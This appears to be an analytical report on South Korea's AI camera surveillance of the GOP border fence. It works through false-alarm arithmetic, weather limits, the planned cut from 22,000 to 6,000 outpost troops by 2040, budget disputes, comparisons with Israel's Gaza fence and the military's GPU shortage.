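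Weather can still limit thermal and short-wave infrared imaging, although according to Lee they are supposed to keep the system working in all conditions. Both often get through haze better than visible light does, but the droplets in thick fog scatter and absorb all three, which shortens the range. Falling snow puts moving specks in front of the camera. Rain cools clothes, leaves and rocks to similar temperatures, so a person stands out less in thermal images. The same can happen on a hot afternoon, when the ground can be as warm as a person's clothing. Leaves block almost all thermal radiation, so a camera with a clear view of a slope in February may have only foliage in front of it in July.

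DAPA doesn't seem to regard the weather problem as solved. In October 2026 the South Korean company IntelliVIX won a 6.2 billion won DAPA project for an "AI guard" meant to detect a person or vehicle at 500 m in fog, snow or rain, according to 이데일리's *500m 밖도 잡는다* (2026). IntelliVIX already sells a camera for bad weather, but the company puts its range at up to 200 m, according to 김's *인텔리빅스, 전천후 AI 카메라 앞세워 국방 시장 공략* (2026). The new project would have to more than double that range on a line where fog is common.

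The existing camera uses gated imaging. It sends out a very short pulse of near-infrared light and opens its shutter only when the reflection from a chosen distance returns. For an object at 200 m, that is about 1.3 millionths of a second after the pulse. Light that bounces off fog close to the camera returns sooner, while the shutter is still closed, so the picture has less glare. Light from the object still has to cross the fog twice, so the range is still limited.

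Better software also does not remove the trade-off between false alarms and missed detections. A team under Yoo Je-hyeok at Duksung Women's University in Seoul developed a correction method for software that finds small objects, such as people and cars, in drone images. The method cut false detections by 39 percent, but the software missed somewhat more real objects, according to 김 (2026), in *드론 AI 오탐지 39% 줄였다*. Drone images from above differ from thermal images along a fence, so the 39 percent figure does not carry over to the border, though the increase in missed objects may well do so.

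### What a filter does to the soldier's workload

AI video analysis can remove most false alarms and still leave dozens a day. Suppose that cameras and sensors in one sector raise 1,000 alarms a day from animals, wind and other harmless causes, and the software removes 95 percent of them, leaving 50. Suppose also that one person crosses each year, and the software has a 98 percent chance of passing on the alarm for that crossing.

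Over a year the soldiers receive 50 × 365 = 18,250 false alarms and, on average, 0.98 real ones. The probability that any given alarm is real is therefore

0.98 / (0.98 + 18,250) ≈ 1 in 18,600.

Without the filter, the chance that an alarm is real would be about 1 in 365,000, assuming the sensors never miss the intruder. The software has made each alarm nearly 20 times as likely to be real, but any given alarm is still almost certainly false.

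The practical gain is still large. A thousand alarms a day is one every 86 seconds. If a soldier needs a minute to check each one, the sector's alarms take almost 17 hours a day to check, and he has no time to look at anything twice. Fifty alarms would take 50 minutes, leaving him time to replay the footage, compare it with a second camera and call the patrol.

His experience of the alarms changes much less. He gets about 17 in an eight-hour shift. If he serves 250 shifts in a year, he will deal with roughly 4,200 false alarms, and there is about a 77 percent chance that the year's one crossing happens on somebody else's shift. This experience gives him good reason to assume that the next alarm is false.

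The chance of catching the intruder is the software's 98 percent detection rate multiplied by the chance that the soldier acts on the alarm. If a tired soldier acts on four alarms in five, the combined chance is about 78 percent. Raising the detection rate to 99 percent would add less than one percentage point, while getting the soldier to act on nine alarms in ten would add almost ten.

Soldiers can catch more people with a stricter filter, even though the software itself misses more of them. Suppose the engineers raise the threshold so that the software removes 99 percent of the harmless alarms but passes on only 90 percent of real crossings. With far fewer interruptions, the soldier acts on 95 percent of the alarms he receives.

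| Invented example | No filter | 95% removed | 99% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms per day | 1,000 | 50 | 10 |
| Average time between alarms | 86 seconds | 29 minutes | 2 h 24 min |
| Real crossing reaches the soldier | 100% | 98% | 90% |
| Chance that an alarm is real | 1 in 365,000 | 1 in 18,600 | 1 in 4,100 |
| Soldier acts on a real alarm | Not estimated | 80% | 95% |
| Intruder caught | Not estimated | 78% | 86% |

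The result depends entirely on how often the soldier is assumed to act on alarms. If he acted on 80 percent of them in both cases, the stricter filter would catch only 72 percent. The Army can't choose a good threshold from the software's performance alone. It would also need to measure how its soldiers respond, for instance by sending people up to the fence unannounced.

The example makes the system look better than it is in two ways. Most of the GOP line has far fewer crossings than one a year per sector. And a 98 percent average is weak evidence of how well the system would detect a trained infiltrator, who would choose fog, tall grass or a camera he knows to be broken.

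### What DAPA has shown

According to Majumdar, DAPA said in its statement of 3 January 2025 that the new cameras had been working efficiently by day, at night and in poor weather, and had reduced the weaknesses caused by false alarms and ageing equipment. He gives no false-alarm rate from before or after the installation, and does not say what share of test intruders the system detected.

The timing weakens the statement, because S-1 had completed the installation only the month before. Cold, dry winter nights are close to ideal for thermal cameras. Some cameras had probably been running longer, but the complete system had not yet operated through spring fog, thick summer foliage or a rainy season.

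The project replaced old cameras and control systems at the same time as it added the AI software, so even a large fall in false alarms would not show that the AI caused it. In March 2021, ministry inspectors blamed the division's frequent false alarms on its old equipment, so new cameras with simple motion detection might have produced much of the improvement. To separate the two effects, DAPA could run the same footage from the new cameras through the AI software and through a simple motion trigger, and count the alarms from each.

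Less sensitive equipment would also give fewer false alarms, so the Army needs to know whether the system still detects people. The false-alarm rate is easy to measure, because 50 a day gives 350 cases in a week. The rate of missed detections is much harder to measure, because real crossings are so rare that the Army would wait decades for enough of them, so it has to stage crossings with its own soldiers. If the system detected all of 149 staged crossings, the Army could say with 95 percent confidence that the system catches at least 98 percent of people under those conditions. One successful night's demonstration would not be nearly enough, and the Army would need a separate series of tests for fog, for rain and for summer leaves.

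According to Defense Mirror, the equipment passed its purchase test in 2023. How much that proves depends on what DAPA required, and the older border system is a reason for caution. Yang's *Forward Area Modernization System Still Defective* reports that all the companies that entered the tests for that system failed to meet the requirements, and evaluators judged them unsuitable. The military then lowered the performance requirements considerably. Yang attributes this to commanders, who saw installing the system as an achievement. The ministry later promoted the system as perfect and able to defend the front with fewer troops.

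That system had 2,749 malfunctions and errors between September 2015 and August 2020, or about 1.5 a day. The figure includes more than false alarms, and Yang does not adjust it for the number of cameras and sensors, so it can't serve as a baseline for the new equipment. It shows that the military keeps records that could be used to calculate a comparable figure for the 22nd Division since January 2025.

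The older failures don't show that people do better without the equipment, because soldiers also missed alarms and misread pictures in those cases. The column in Asia Business Daily cites them as proof that no surveillance is as reliable as a human being. The columnist is right that the military promised "impeccable vigilance" and did not deliver it, but he appears to merge two crossings, one by a man who left through a drain in 2020 and one by the man who climbed the fence in 2022.

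The military has handled more recent crossings better, though they are a poor test of the AI. On 20 August 2024, a North Korean soldier walked across the MDL in Goseong, in the 22nd Division's sector. The Joint Chiefs said troops had tracked him since before he crossed and led him to safety. S-1 would not finish its work for another four months, so it is unclear whether any of the new cameras played a part. On 3 July 2025, an unarmed man crossed in the central-western section, and troops followed him for about 20 hours before taking him in. Another North Korean soldier crossed on the central front on 19 October 2025, and the Joint Chiefs reported that troops had spotted and tracked him near the line.

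The two crossings of 2025 took place outside the 22nd Division's sector, so they provide no evidence about the cameras there. They suggest that ordinary surveillance can work well when soldiers respond to it, though all three men were defectors, whom the troops could wait for and guide. As with the earlier cases, the record omits any crossing that nobody noticed.

### The larger upgrade in 2026

In January 2025 DAPA said it would use the 22nd Division's technologies in a larger project, the GOP Scientific Border System Performance Improvement Project. Majumdar thought other units on the GOP line would very likely receive similar cameras.

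At least one other division had some form of AI surveillance by the summer of 2026. On 13 August Defence Minister Ahn Gyu-back visited the 5th Infantry Division on the central front and inspected troops at guard posts and general outposts and an "AI guard operations centre", according to *안규백 국방장관, 육군 5사단 GP·GOP 점검* (오, 2026). He told the soldiers to respond to any incident as if by conditioned reflex. That is hard for people who deal with false alarms every night, and it will be easier if the centre's software produces few of them. It is unclear whether the 5th Division has the same S-1 equipment as the 22nd.

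*육군 'GOP 경비여단' 창설 추진* (박, 2026) reports that the Army told the parliamentary audit on 19 October that its move to AI-based guarding would include the coast as well as the GOP line. About a month later, funding for the equipment was in doubt. *GOP 과학화경계 내년 예산 90% 잘려* (전, 2026) reports that the Assembly had cut the larger project's 2027 budget by 90 percent, to 5.1 billion won, which implies that the government had asked for about 51 billion won. The article describes the project as effectively at a standstill.

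The remaining sum is less than the 6.2 billion won for IntelliVIX's development project, and it could hardly pay for new cameras along most of a 250 km line. 전's article appeared on 22 November, ten days before the legal deadline for passing the budget, and lawmakers can restore money in the final negotiations. If they left the cut in place, most front-line divisions will probably keep their current equipment through 2027. The first two dedicated border units are due in October 2027 in the 5th and 22nd Divisions, which are further along than most.

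## Fewer conscripts and the April 2026 plan to cut outpost troops

The defence ministry wants AI surveillance along the whole GOP line mainly because it expects to have far fewer soldiers. South Korea had about 560,000 active troops in 2019 and 450,000 in July 2025, according to official figures in Stars and Stripes (2026), a US military newspaper. In April 2026 Defence Minister Ahn Gyu-back announced a plan to cut the 22,000 troops on the GOP line to about 6,000.

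### Fewer young men

The armed forces lost 110,000 people in those six years, about a fifth of their strength. In 2023 the Korea Institute for Defense Analysis (KIDA) projected that troop numbers would not fall to around 450,000 until 2033, but they reached that level two years later, as Yi wrote in *What Lee Jae Myung's selective enlistment plan means for Korea's shrinking military* (2026). KIDA expects fewer than 400,000 troops in 2038 if the system stays as it is.

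Falling births explain only part of the decline so far. In 2018 the government began to shorten Army service from 21 months to 18. Even with the same number of recruits each year, that change reduces the number of Army conscripts serving at any one time by a seventh.

At a dinner with reporters in Seoul on 7 April 2026, Ahn said he expected the number of conscripts to fall again, from 220,000 in 2025 to around 160,000. He based this on about 118,000 "newborns" in 2023, according to The Korea Times' *Defense minister pushes military overhaul to address troop shortage*. But South Korea's statistics office counted about 230,000 births that year. At the usual ratio of about 105 boys to 100 girls, some 118,000 of those babies were boys, so the 118,000 figure evidently counts only boys.

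The 160,000 must be the number of conscripts serving at one time, because it is larger than the group of boys who would supply a year's recruits. With 18 months of service, one and a half yearly intakes are in uniform at once. If every boy born in 2023 became a conscript, that would give

118,000 × 1.5 = 177,000.

Ahn's figure is 90 percent of that, which leaves little room for men who are unfit to serve or who become officers or sergeants instead. The longer terms in the Navy and Air Force, 20 and 21 months, raise the total only slightly. The real number could well be lower than 160,000. Stars and Stripes cites a forecast of 100,000 eligible men a year by 2045, enough to keep about 150,000 in uniform.

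A boy born in 2023 turns 20 in 2043, so the drop is further off than The Korea Times's "in coming years" suggests. Births stayed above 430,000 a year from 2005 to 2015 and fell steeply only after that, so the number of 20-year-old men should stay fairly high until about 2035. Military sources described the ministry's plans as preparation for a second "population cliff" after 2035, according to NewsTomato's *2040년까지 단계적 병력 감축…국방총인력 50만 목표 2차 국방개혁 착수* (2026).

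Ahn's starting figure of 220,000 is harder to reconcile with other numbers. NewsTomato says rank-and-file soldiers make up 60 percent of the force, which would be about 270,000 of 450,000. Ahn may have been counting only the Army.

### From 22,000 to 6,000

Two days after the dinner, the Russian state news agency TASS reported in *South Korea to pivot to AI border surveillance amid baby shortage* that Ahn had explained the timing in a Facebook post. He wrote that the ministry would cut the number of outpost troops gradually, aiming for 6,000 by 2040. TASS describes the cut as two-thirds, but a reduction from 22,000 to 6,000 is 73 percent.

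| | Now | Planned for 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Troops on the GOP line | 22,000 | 6,000 |
| Per kilometre | 88 | 24 |
| On duty at once per kilometre, in three equal shifts | 29 | 8 |
| The same, if a third of the troops do other work | 20 | 5 |

The averages assume a 250 km line with troops spread evenly along it. The fence is longer than that because it runs up and down mountains, and the Army will presumably keep more people where crossings are likely. NewsTomato also describes the 22,000 as guards in the "front-line area", which might include some troops in guard posts ahead of the fence. The third row assumes that everyone stands watch eight hours a day, with no leave or sickness. The last row is probably more realistic, since a company needs cooks, drivers and repair crews however good its cameras are.

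Along a 30 km stretch, about the length of the 22nd Division's land border, the cut would reduce the number of soldiers from 2,640 to 720, roughly one large battalion.

It is less clear what would happen to the other 16,000. Ahn's plan relies on "mobile response units" as well as AI surveillance, according to The Korea Times, so some of the soldiers would presumably move back from the fence to join these units. But the armed forces are to lose about 100,000 active troops over the same period. If the Army counts the 16,000 towards that total, many of the posts will disappear, and the response force will have to draw its soldiers from elsewhere.

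### From guarding a line to watching an area

Stars and Stripes, citing the Korea JoongAng Daily, quoted Ahn as saying in April, "We can no longer maintain the old system." He described that system as hundreds of thousands of troops lined up along the fence. This exaggerates the present arrangement, since the GOP line has 22,000 troops and many already sit in control rooms. Still, the Army would have to change how it guards the border, as well as how many people it uses.

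Each sentry or foot patrol can see only a short stretch of fence, especially at night or in fog, so an army that relies on them needs soldiers in proportion to the length of the line. Under the new arrangement, cameras and sensors would watch the fence and the ground on both sides, and soldiers would go only where something happened. The Army would then need enough people in the control rooms to judge the alerts and enough teams on standby to reach any part of the fence in time.

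The number of teams depends heavily on how fast they can move. Suppose each team has eight soldiers and has to reach any point on its stretch of fence within 10 minutes. On foot, at 4 km an hour, a team can cover about 670 m in each direction, or 1.3 km of fence. The whole line would need about 188 such teams. With three shifts, that is about 4,500 soldiers, three quarters of the planned 6,000. In vehicles that average 15 km an hour on mountain tracks, each team could cover 5 km, so 50 teams would be enough, with 1,200 soldiers across the three shifts.

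These speeds are invented, but the 12th Division's experience suggests that reaching the fence in 10 minutes is hard. One of its companies took about 15 minutes even after it received mountain vehicles. A plan with 6,000 soldiers therefore needs roads and vehicles nearly as much as software.

Early warning gives the teams more time. If a camera detects someone 500 m north of the fence who is walking at 4 km an hour, that person will take seven and a half minutes to reach it. At 1 km the warning is 15 minutes, but at that distance a person may cover too few pixels for the software to recognise. Someone creeping through woods and minefields moves much more slowly, which helps the guards as long as the cameras keep that person in view.

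The longer the Army takes to respond to a crossing, the larger the area it has to search. A person walking south at 4 km an hour could be anywhere within about 0.7 km of the crossing point after 10 minutes, a half-circle of some 0.7 square kilometres. After 30 minutes the half-circle covers 6.3 square kilometres, nine times as much, and the Army would be searching it with fewer soldiers unless the mobile units arrived quickly.

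Equipment failures would also strain a smaller force more. The rains of 2020 damaged 15.9 km of optical cable on the fence. The Army would need about 950 soldiers to cover those gaps with a sentry every 50 m in three shifts. That is 4 percent of the troops now on the GOP line but 16 percent of a force of 6,000, not counting soldiers standing watch elsewhere. The ministry could keep a reserve for such failures in the response units, but it would have to train those soldiers to guard the fence too.

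### The 2040 reform

The cut on the GOP line is part of a larger reorganisation that Ahn began to describe a few months after taking office. At a press conference on 30 September 2025, he said the country needed a total defence force of around 500,000, of whom 350,000 would be active combat troops. The ministry told The Asia Business Daily that civilian employees, military contractors and standing reservists would make up the other 150,000. Ahn also suggested outsourcing all non-combat units.

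The current total of about 560,000 matches the number of active troops in 2019, but it includes civilians. By 2040 the ministry would therefore cut about 100,000 active troops and add about 40,000 other people. NewsTomato reports that the ministry plans three phases of roughly five years, the first ending in 2030. A ministry official said earlier reforms had caused difficulties by cutting troops too quickly, so the new plan adjusts the numbers year by year.

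Rank-and-file soldiers, most of them conscripts, would fall from 60 percent of active troops to 37 percent by 2040, while officers and sergeants would rise from 40 percent to 63 percent. With the total falling from 450,000 to 350,000, those shares mean roughly 130,000 rank-and-file soldiers instead of 270,000, and 220,000 officers and sergeants instead of 180,000. The ministry would need about 40,000 more officers and sergeants while having fewer young men to choose from.

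Judging by these targets, the falling birth rate explains only part of the border cut, which Ahn called "a necessity, not a choice." If the GOP line lost troops at the same rate as the armed forces as a whole, it would keep about 17,000. At the rate for the rank and file, it would still keep more than 10,000. The further reduction to 6,000 is a decision to use scarce soldiers elsewhere. A minister could defend that decision because guard duty takes up combat units' training time, but it makes sense only if the equipment can do much of the soldiers' work at the fence.

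### Recruiting people who stay longer

To find the career soldiers, the ministry wants to recruit 50,000 technical specialists as noncommissioned officers (NCOs), who rank between ordinary soldiers and commissioned officers. They would operate advanced equipment and could use their skills in civilian jobs afterwards. Military service would remain compulsory, but a young man could choose a longer, better-paid term. The government calls this "selective enlistment".

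The government has changed the terms. In June 2026 President Lee Jae Myung was proposing 10 months for ordinary conscripts or 36 months for NCOs, but the ministry was reluctant to shorten conscript service. By August the choice was 18 to 21 months or four to five years, as Yi reported in *Lee pushes for 'selective enlistment' to build smart, strong armed forces* (2026). Ahn had proposed nearly the same terms in April.

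Excluding basic training and leave, a 10-month conscript might spend little more than half a year on the GOP line, barely enough to see his stretch in both summer and winter. An NCO who stays four or five years can learn which alarms a particular camera tends to raise in rain. The government has not said how many of the 50,000 specialists would work on border surveillance, though a control room seems an obvious place for them.

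The ministry may not find enough volunteers. Yi quotes Lee Il-woo of the Korea Defense Network, who says that few people already apply for short-term NCO posts and that many would rather start a civilian career than take a junior NCO's pay. Yang Uk, a research fellow at the Asan Institute, doubts that recruitment could maintain troop levels with so few young people. To attract more applicants, the ministry plans to raise a staff sergeant's starting salary to about 40 million won a year (about $27,000) by 2029. The raise should attract some, but the forces will still compete with civilian employers for the same shrinking age group.

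Reservists are meant to fill other gaps. At a reform seminar on 9 June 2026, the ministry set a target of 50,000 standing reservists by 2040, according to 임 (2026), in *현역병 ‘4→3계급’ 축소... 국방부, 64년 만의 군 인력 구조 대수술*. It plans to increase such posts from 3,700 to 7,000 in 2027. Adding another 3,300 every year after that would bring the total to 49,900 in 2040.

### Handing the coast to the Coast Guard

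Ahn said in April that the military would pass coastal surveillance to the Coast Guard, a civilian agency outside the defence ministry. By the June seminar, the ministry was only reviewing the idea because it first had to consult other ministries. In his speech that day, Ahn called for AI-based surveillance of coasts, rivers and the GOP line, Jeon reported in *Defense minister calls for AI-driven military overhaul to meet shifting war paradigm* (2026). In October, the Army's own plans for AI-based guarding still included the coast.

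Transferring coastal guard duty to the Coast Guard would help the 22nd Division most, since 70 of the 100 km it watches are coast. But a man who swam around the end of the fence would then cross from one agency's area into another's. Even within the military's own alert network, soldiers took 31 minutes to report the swimmer in February 2021. After a transfer, the two services would need a shared surveillance picture of the shore and rules on which one responds to an intruder.

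### Moving the Civilian Control Line

As part of the same reform, the ministry announced on 17 June 2026 that it would move the Civilian Control Line. The law allows the line to lie up to 10 km from the MDL, and the ministry will reduce the average distance from about 8 km to 6 km, according to *Defense ministry to redraw Civilian Control Line near inter-Korean border* (Bahk, 2026). The distance will still vary with the terrain.

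The ministry also wants to lift land-use restrictions on 450 square kilometres around military sites south of the MDL, but has withheld the locations because it fears property speculation. In 2027 it will remove 23 anti-tank barriers and other obstacles that it considers of little military use, including some in Paju and Yanggu. An app will replace residents' handwritten entry forms, and farmers will be able to fly agricultural drones over whole districts with a day's notice, as Financial News reported in *Defense Ministry to Shift Civilian Control Line North* (2026).

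A smaller closed area takes fewer soldiers to control, but it also gives them less time to find someone who gets past the fence. The GOP fence stands 2 km south of the MDL, so the average distance from the fence to the Civilian Control Line will shrink from about 6 km to 4 km. Someone walking at 4 km an hour would cover that distance in an hour instead of an hour and a half. Beyond the line, a stranger on a road is much less suspicious, and soldiers are more likely to run into farmers and visitors during a search.

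A soldier finally noticed the swimmer of February 2021 in this strip, at a checkpoint on the Civilian Control Line. The ministry says it will first relocate the checkpoints and add fences and cameras, which should preserve that second chance to spot someone. It will have to fund these measures as well as the GOP line.

### Money

The government assigned 50 billion won to upgrading the GOP line's surveillance system in its draft 2027 budget, which the cabinet approved on 1 September 2026, according to *국방비, 73조⋯KF-21 예산 두배·핵잠 예산 첫 반영* (최, 2026). That was less than 0.1% of the 73.3 trillion won defence budget. Spread over 250 km, it came to 200 million won per kilometre, half of what one armed sentry robot cost in 2010. The government assigned more than three times as much, 169.9 billion won, to robots that find and remove explosives.

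Spending across the armed forces on systems that combine crewed and uncrewed equipment, including AI, robots and drones, was to rise from 800 billion won in 2026 to 1.2 trillion won in 2027. It is unclear how much of the 2026 money went to the border, or how much the GOP upgrade received that year.

In November lawmakers cut funding for the upgrade by 90 percent, which would leave about 20 million won per kilometre. On 2 December the National Assembly passed a defence budget of 72.6 trillion won, 7.3 percent more than in 2026 but a net 621.8 billion won below the draft. The Korea Herald's *2027 defense budget to rise 7.3%, surpassing 70 tr-won mark* (2026) attributes the reduction mainly to the stronger won, which made weapons purchases cheaper. The exchange rate would hardly explain a cut to fence cameras if the Army bought them from a South Korean company, as it did for the 22nd Division.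 It is unclear whether the final budget restored the money for the GOP line.

A year's delay would not ruin a plan that runs to 2040, but if soldiers leave the fence on schedule and the equipment comes late, the Army will have to guard parts of the line in the old way with too few people. The Army cannot delay the fall in conscripts to match a delay in buying cameras, and KIDA's forecast was already eight years too optimistic once.

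### Approval

Ahn expected the president to approve the whole reform in the third or fourth quarter of 2026. As of the June seminar, the ministry planned to work out the details by July. On 5 August Ahn presented the reform to Lee, including the 6,000 figure and new guard brigades under the Army's corps. He still had to take it through the Defence Reform Committee before asking for formal approval. At that point, a ministry official expected to settle the plan by autumn.

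Ahn left before that process ended, and Kang Shin-chul replaced him in September. On 30 November the government named a new Army chief of staff in a reshuffle of six four-star posts (Hwang, *Six new four-star generals*, 2026). The new chief replaces Kim Gyu-ha, who led the Army when it presented its new border units in October.

Lee has continued to promote the recruitment scheme under the new minister. In his Armed Forces Day speech on 1 October, he again promised to let young men choose between a short term as a soldier and a longer one as a technical NCO, NewsTomato reported. His office had said in August that it would produce a detailed plan by the end of the year and start the scheme in 2027, according to *대통령 띄운 ‘선택 모병제’… 靑 “연내 발표, 2027년 시행”* (이, 2026).

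As of early December 2026, it is unclear whether Lee has approved the wider reform. The ministry official said in August that the rate of troop cuts could be made public only after approval, so it is also unclear how many soldiers are to leave the GOP line by the end of the first phase in 2030.

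## Objections to the plan and the ministry's replies, 2026

Few critics of the April plan object to the cameras themselves. Koo Bon-young, an editorial adviser at Financial News, wrote in *Even in the AI era, a strong military is essential* (2026) that expanding AI surveillance is the right direction in theory and perhaps unavoidable given the low birth rate. He objects to removing 16,000 soldiers before anyone has carefully examined how well the system works.

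Ahn had already tried to calm such worries. "There is no need to fear that troop numbers will be reduced tomorrow," he wrote on Facebook, according to TASS. He promised to make the cut in phases, which answers Koo only if each phase depends on results. The ministry could, for example, withdraw soldiers from a sector only after the cameras there had detected enough staged crossings. If the phases instead follow the falling number of conscripts, soldiers will leave on schedule whether or not the cameras work. Ahn gave a target year and a troop number, but he doesn't seem to have named a test that the equipment must pass first.

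### Israel's fence around Gaza

Koo's main example is the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. In his account, Israel relied on a fence fitted with sensitive sensors and moved many of its guards to the West Bank. Hamas then took Israel by surprise, he writes, and killed more than 1,000 Israelis.

The Israeli military's own inquiries, summarised publicly in February 2025, put much of the blame on misjudgements by officers. Intelligence officers had believed for years that Hamas did not want a major war. They had obtained a Hamas plan for a mass assault and judged it beyond the group's ability. On the night before the attack, officers noticed and discussed unusual signs in Gaza but did not put the border units on full alert.

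The sensors failed because Hamas used small drones and gunfire to destroy cameras and remote-controlled guns along the fence, and commanders soon could no longer see what was happening. Fewer than 800 soldiers were guarding about 60 km of border that morning, and several thousand people crossed it. The Israeli military had prepared for small raids at a few points and expected warning of anything larger.

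Israel's most important failure was probably disregarding the warnings, because even a few hours' notice would have let it send more troops and aircraft. The small garrison then made the surprise attack far deadlier. The fence contributed mainly by making commanders confident that so few soldiers were enough. Koo is right about that confidence, though the inquiries suggest that Israel's officers trusted their own assessment of Hamas at least as much as they trusted the fence.

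South Korea also has a record of disregarded warnings, but the cause is different. Yang's *Forward Area Modernization System Still Defective* cites a Joint Chiefs analysis from the first half of 2020, which found that each GOP company outpost had a false alarm every four and a half minutes on average, or 320 a day. Soldiers in a control room with that many false alarms learn to distrust the equipment, whereas the Israeli officers misjudged what an enemy intended. AI video analysis may help with the false alarms, but it can't determine whether North Korea is bluffing.

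The comparison with the DMZ also depends on the terrain and the forces behind the border. The attackers from Gaza could gather a short distance from the fence, and Israeli villages were just behind it. A North Korean force would have to cross the DMZ, much of it wooded, mountainous and mined, and would then meet the combat units in the FEBA. Israel had no comparable second line near Gaza that morning.

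The plan would bring troop density on the GOP line much closer to Israel's on the Gaza border, which was about 13 soldiers per kilometre. The GOP line has 88 now and would have 24 in 2040. North Korea also has artillery that could destroy cameras over a whole sector, which Hamas did with much lighter weapons. Satellites and other intelligence sources would have a fair chance of detecting preparations for an invasion. Gaza is a better guide to a sudden raid by a few hundred people at one place, because the preparations could be small enough to hide.

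Shin Won-shik drew a different conclusion from the Hamas attack. In October 2023, as the new defence minister, he cited it as a reason to suspend the military agreement with North Korea, according to GZERO Media's *Hamas attacks prompt South Korean security rethink*. The agreement limited drones and foot patrols near the DMZ, and Shin wanted more surveillance. His position is compatible with Koo's, which is that the Army should keep more soldiers, as long as the country has enough people for both.

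Israel has also found it difficult to keep every guard in place for long, even after a recent disaster on its border. JNS's *Concern at reduced IDF presence near Gaza Strip* reports that the government planned to reduce the number of reservists on duty from 60,000 to 40,000 in 2026. The military therefore withdrew some of the reservists guarding communities 4 to 7 km from Gaza and left gate duty to local civilian teams, over the objections of the communities' security coordinators.

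*The Foundation of National Security Lies in Soldiers*, a January 2024 column in Asia Economy, had made a similar case against relying on AI. It cited Pearl Harbor and the North Korean invasion of June 1950, after which Seoul fell within three days. Both are poor evidence for human guards, because humans were on watch both times. At Pearl Harbor, a radar crew detected the approaching aircraft, but an officer told them not to worry about it.

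### How quickly soldiers could arrive

Koo quotes Joo Eun-sik, head of the Institute for National Security Strategy, as saying that "AI can assist in surveillance, but it cannot fully replace humans." Koo adds that sensors can malfunction and that AI can't respond immediately to a surprise attack. Soldiers are also still needed to stop intruders that cameras detect.

The ministry's answer is the mobile response units that Ahn mentioned in April. The Korea Times did not report their size, location or arrival time. Koo proposes that the military upgrade the thermal cameras and secure routes for bringing troops up from the second line before it withdraws anyone from the fence.

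The effect of the cut depends on who is crossing the border. A few soldiers can deal with one defector, so speed matters more than numbers. In an invasion, the units in the forward edge of the battle area (FEBA) would do most of the fighting with or without the cut. Losing 16,000 guards would matter most if several dozen armed men raided a single outpost. In 2040, an average of 48 South Korean soldiers would be within a kilometre of any point on the line, instead of 176, and many of those 48 would be off duty.

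Reinforcements would then have to come by road. Suppose a company of 120 soldiers needs 10 minutes to get into its trucks and then drives 10 km at 15 km an hour on a mountain track. It arrives after

10 + (10 ÷ 15) × 60 = 50 minutes.

If a camera detects the raiders as they cross the MDL, they still have to walk 2 km to the fence, which takes half an hour at 4 km an hour. They then have 20 minutes there before the company arrives. The company could arrive in 30 minutes if a better road let it travel at 30 km an hour, or if its base were only 5 km away.

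Basing the companies closer together takes many more soldiers. A company that covers 10 km of road in each direction can serve 20 km of the line, so 13 companies would be enough for all of it. If each company covered only 5 km in each direction, the Army would need 25. If only a third of the soldiers are on alert at any time, the response force comes to about 4,700 people with 13 companies and 9,000 with 25. The Army could therefore need more than half of the 16,000 soldiers it removes from the fence for a response force based a few kilometres behind it.

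The Army could give the job to combat units already in the FEBA (forward edge of the battle area), but a company that must be in its trucks within 10 minutes can't leave for an exercise two valleys away. Keeping more of these units on alert for the fence would leave them less time to train.

These speeds also depend on a clear road. Snow, a landslide or a few shells could close the only track to an outpost, and helicopters may be unable to fly in the fog common on the eastern ridges. Koo's request for routes is sensible, and another road might protect a vulnerable stretch better than another camera would.

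A large garrison doesn't guarantee a quick response either. In July 2026 the opposition People Power Party criticized Ahn because soldiers had manned front-line posts with unloaded guns. Those soldiers were close to the fence but could not have fired back at once.

### The missing GPUs

On 28 April 2026, three weeks after Ahn's announcement, a newspaper report questioned whether the military had enough computers for its plan. Asia Economy's *Only 1% of Needed GPUs Secured, No Place to Store Them* concerns graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing for modern AI. The military estimated that it needed about 50,000. The Defense Integrated Data Center had 32, the computer rooms of the armed services had 55, and a data centre for wartime communications had 4. The Agency for Defense Development, which researches weapons, had another 480. Together that is

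32 + 55 + 4 + 480 = 571,

or 1.1 percent of the estimated need. Without the research agency, the military had only 91.

Buying more GPUs would not solve the problem quickly. The military had planned to add 320 in 2025 but gave up because it had no suitable space. Its two integrated data centres, in Yongin and Gyeryong, have room, power and cooling for a total of 729. National Intelligence Service security rules bar the military from using private cloud companies. A new military data centre would have to be underground and protected against electromagnetic pulses and chemical, biological and radiological attack. The military expected it to cost more than 2 trillion won. A military official told Asia Economy that the military was preparing to build more centres.

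The article presents all this as a reason to doubt the cut on the GOP line. But it gives 50,000 as the number the military needs to put its AI capabilities into effect, and has no separate figure for border cameras. The armed forces have projects that are much more demanding than the cameras. Suon Choi, a research fellow at KIDA, lists several in *South Korean Military-AI Integration* (2026), including an "AI staff officer" model that the ministry wants by 2028 and a command system for South Korean and US forces with AI-based analysis, due by 2029.

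Border cameras need far less computing than training their neural network does, because most of the heavy work is done before anyone installs them. To train the network, engineers run it on a huge number of examples and adjust its internal settings after each batch. The settings then stay fixed, and the software runs the network once for each new picture.

A rough calculation shows the difference. Suppose the GOP line has a camera position every 250 m, each with a thermal and a short-wave infrared camera. That makes 2,000 video streams. If the software examines 10 pictures a second from each stream and needs 100 billion arithmetic operations per picture, the whole line requires

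2,000 × 10 × 100 billion = 2,000 trillion operations a second.

Twenty data-centre GPUs would be enough for the line if each sustained 100 trillion operations a second, a modest rate for a recent GPU. If that estimate is ten times too low, the line would need 200, still well under the 571 that the military already has.

One such GPU could also train the camera software in about three and a half days, assuming a million labelled pictures, 100 passes through them and three times as much work per picture as in ordinary use. Training a language model with 100 billion adjustable settings on 10 trillion fragments of text requires about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which would take two weeks on 50,000 GPUs and more than three years on 571. A military that wants to train models of that size has good reason to ask for tens of thousands of chips.

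The Army would probably put small processors in the cameras or the nearest control room instead of sending every picture to Yongin. A processor near the fence can send a short clip when it detects something, which uses much less network capacity than continuous video. It also keeps working if the connection to the data centre fails. The 22nd Division has used AI video analysis since January 2025, when the military had almost no GPUs outside its research agency, so the shortage evidently did not prevent that installation.

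The shortage could still slow improvements. Engineers may want to collect footage from every division and season, retrain the software and test many versions of it, all on computers inside the military network. The Army's wider plans would add to the demand. *육군, 2034년까지 전 부대 지능형 전환… DMZ 지뢰 작전 공방에 갇힌 계룡대* (이, 2026) reports that the Army told the October 2026 audit it wants to make all its units "smart" by 2034, with AI that monitors how each unit is running for signs of trouble. The ministry also opened the first of five planned regional research centres in Pangyo, south of Seoul, on 12 October, according to *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems* (Jhoo, 2026). Researchers there will train robots for work such as mine clearance, which will do little to improve the cameras on the fence.

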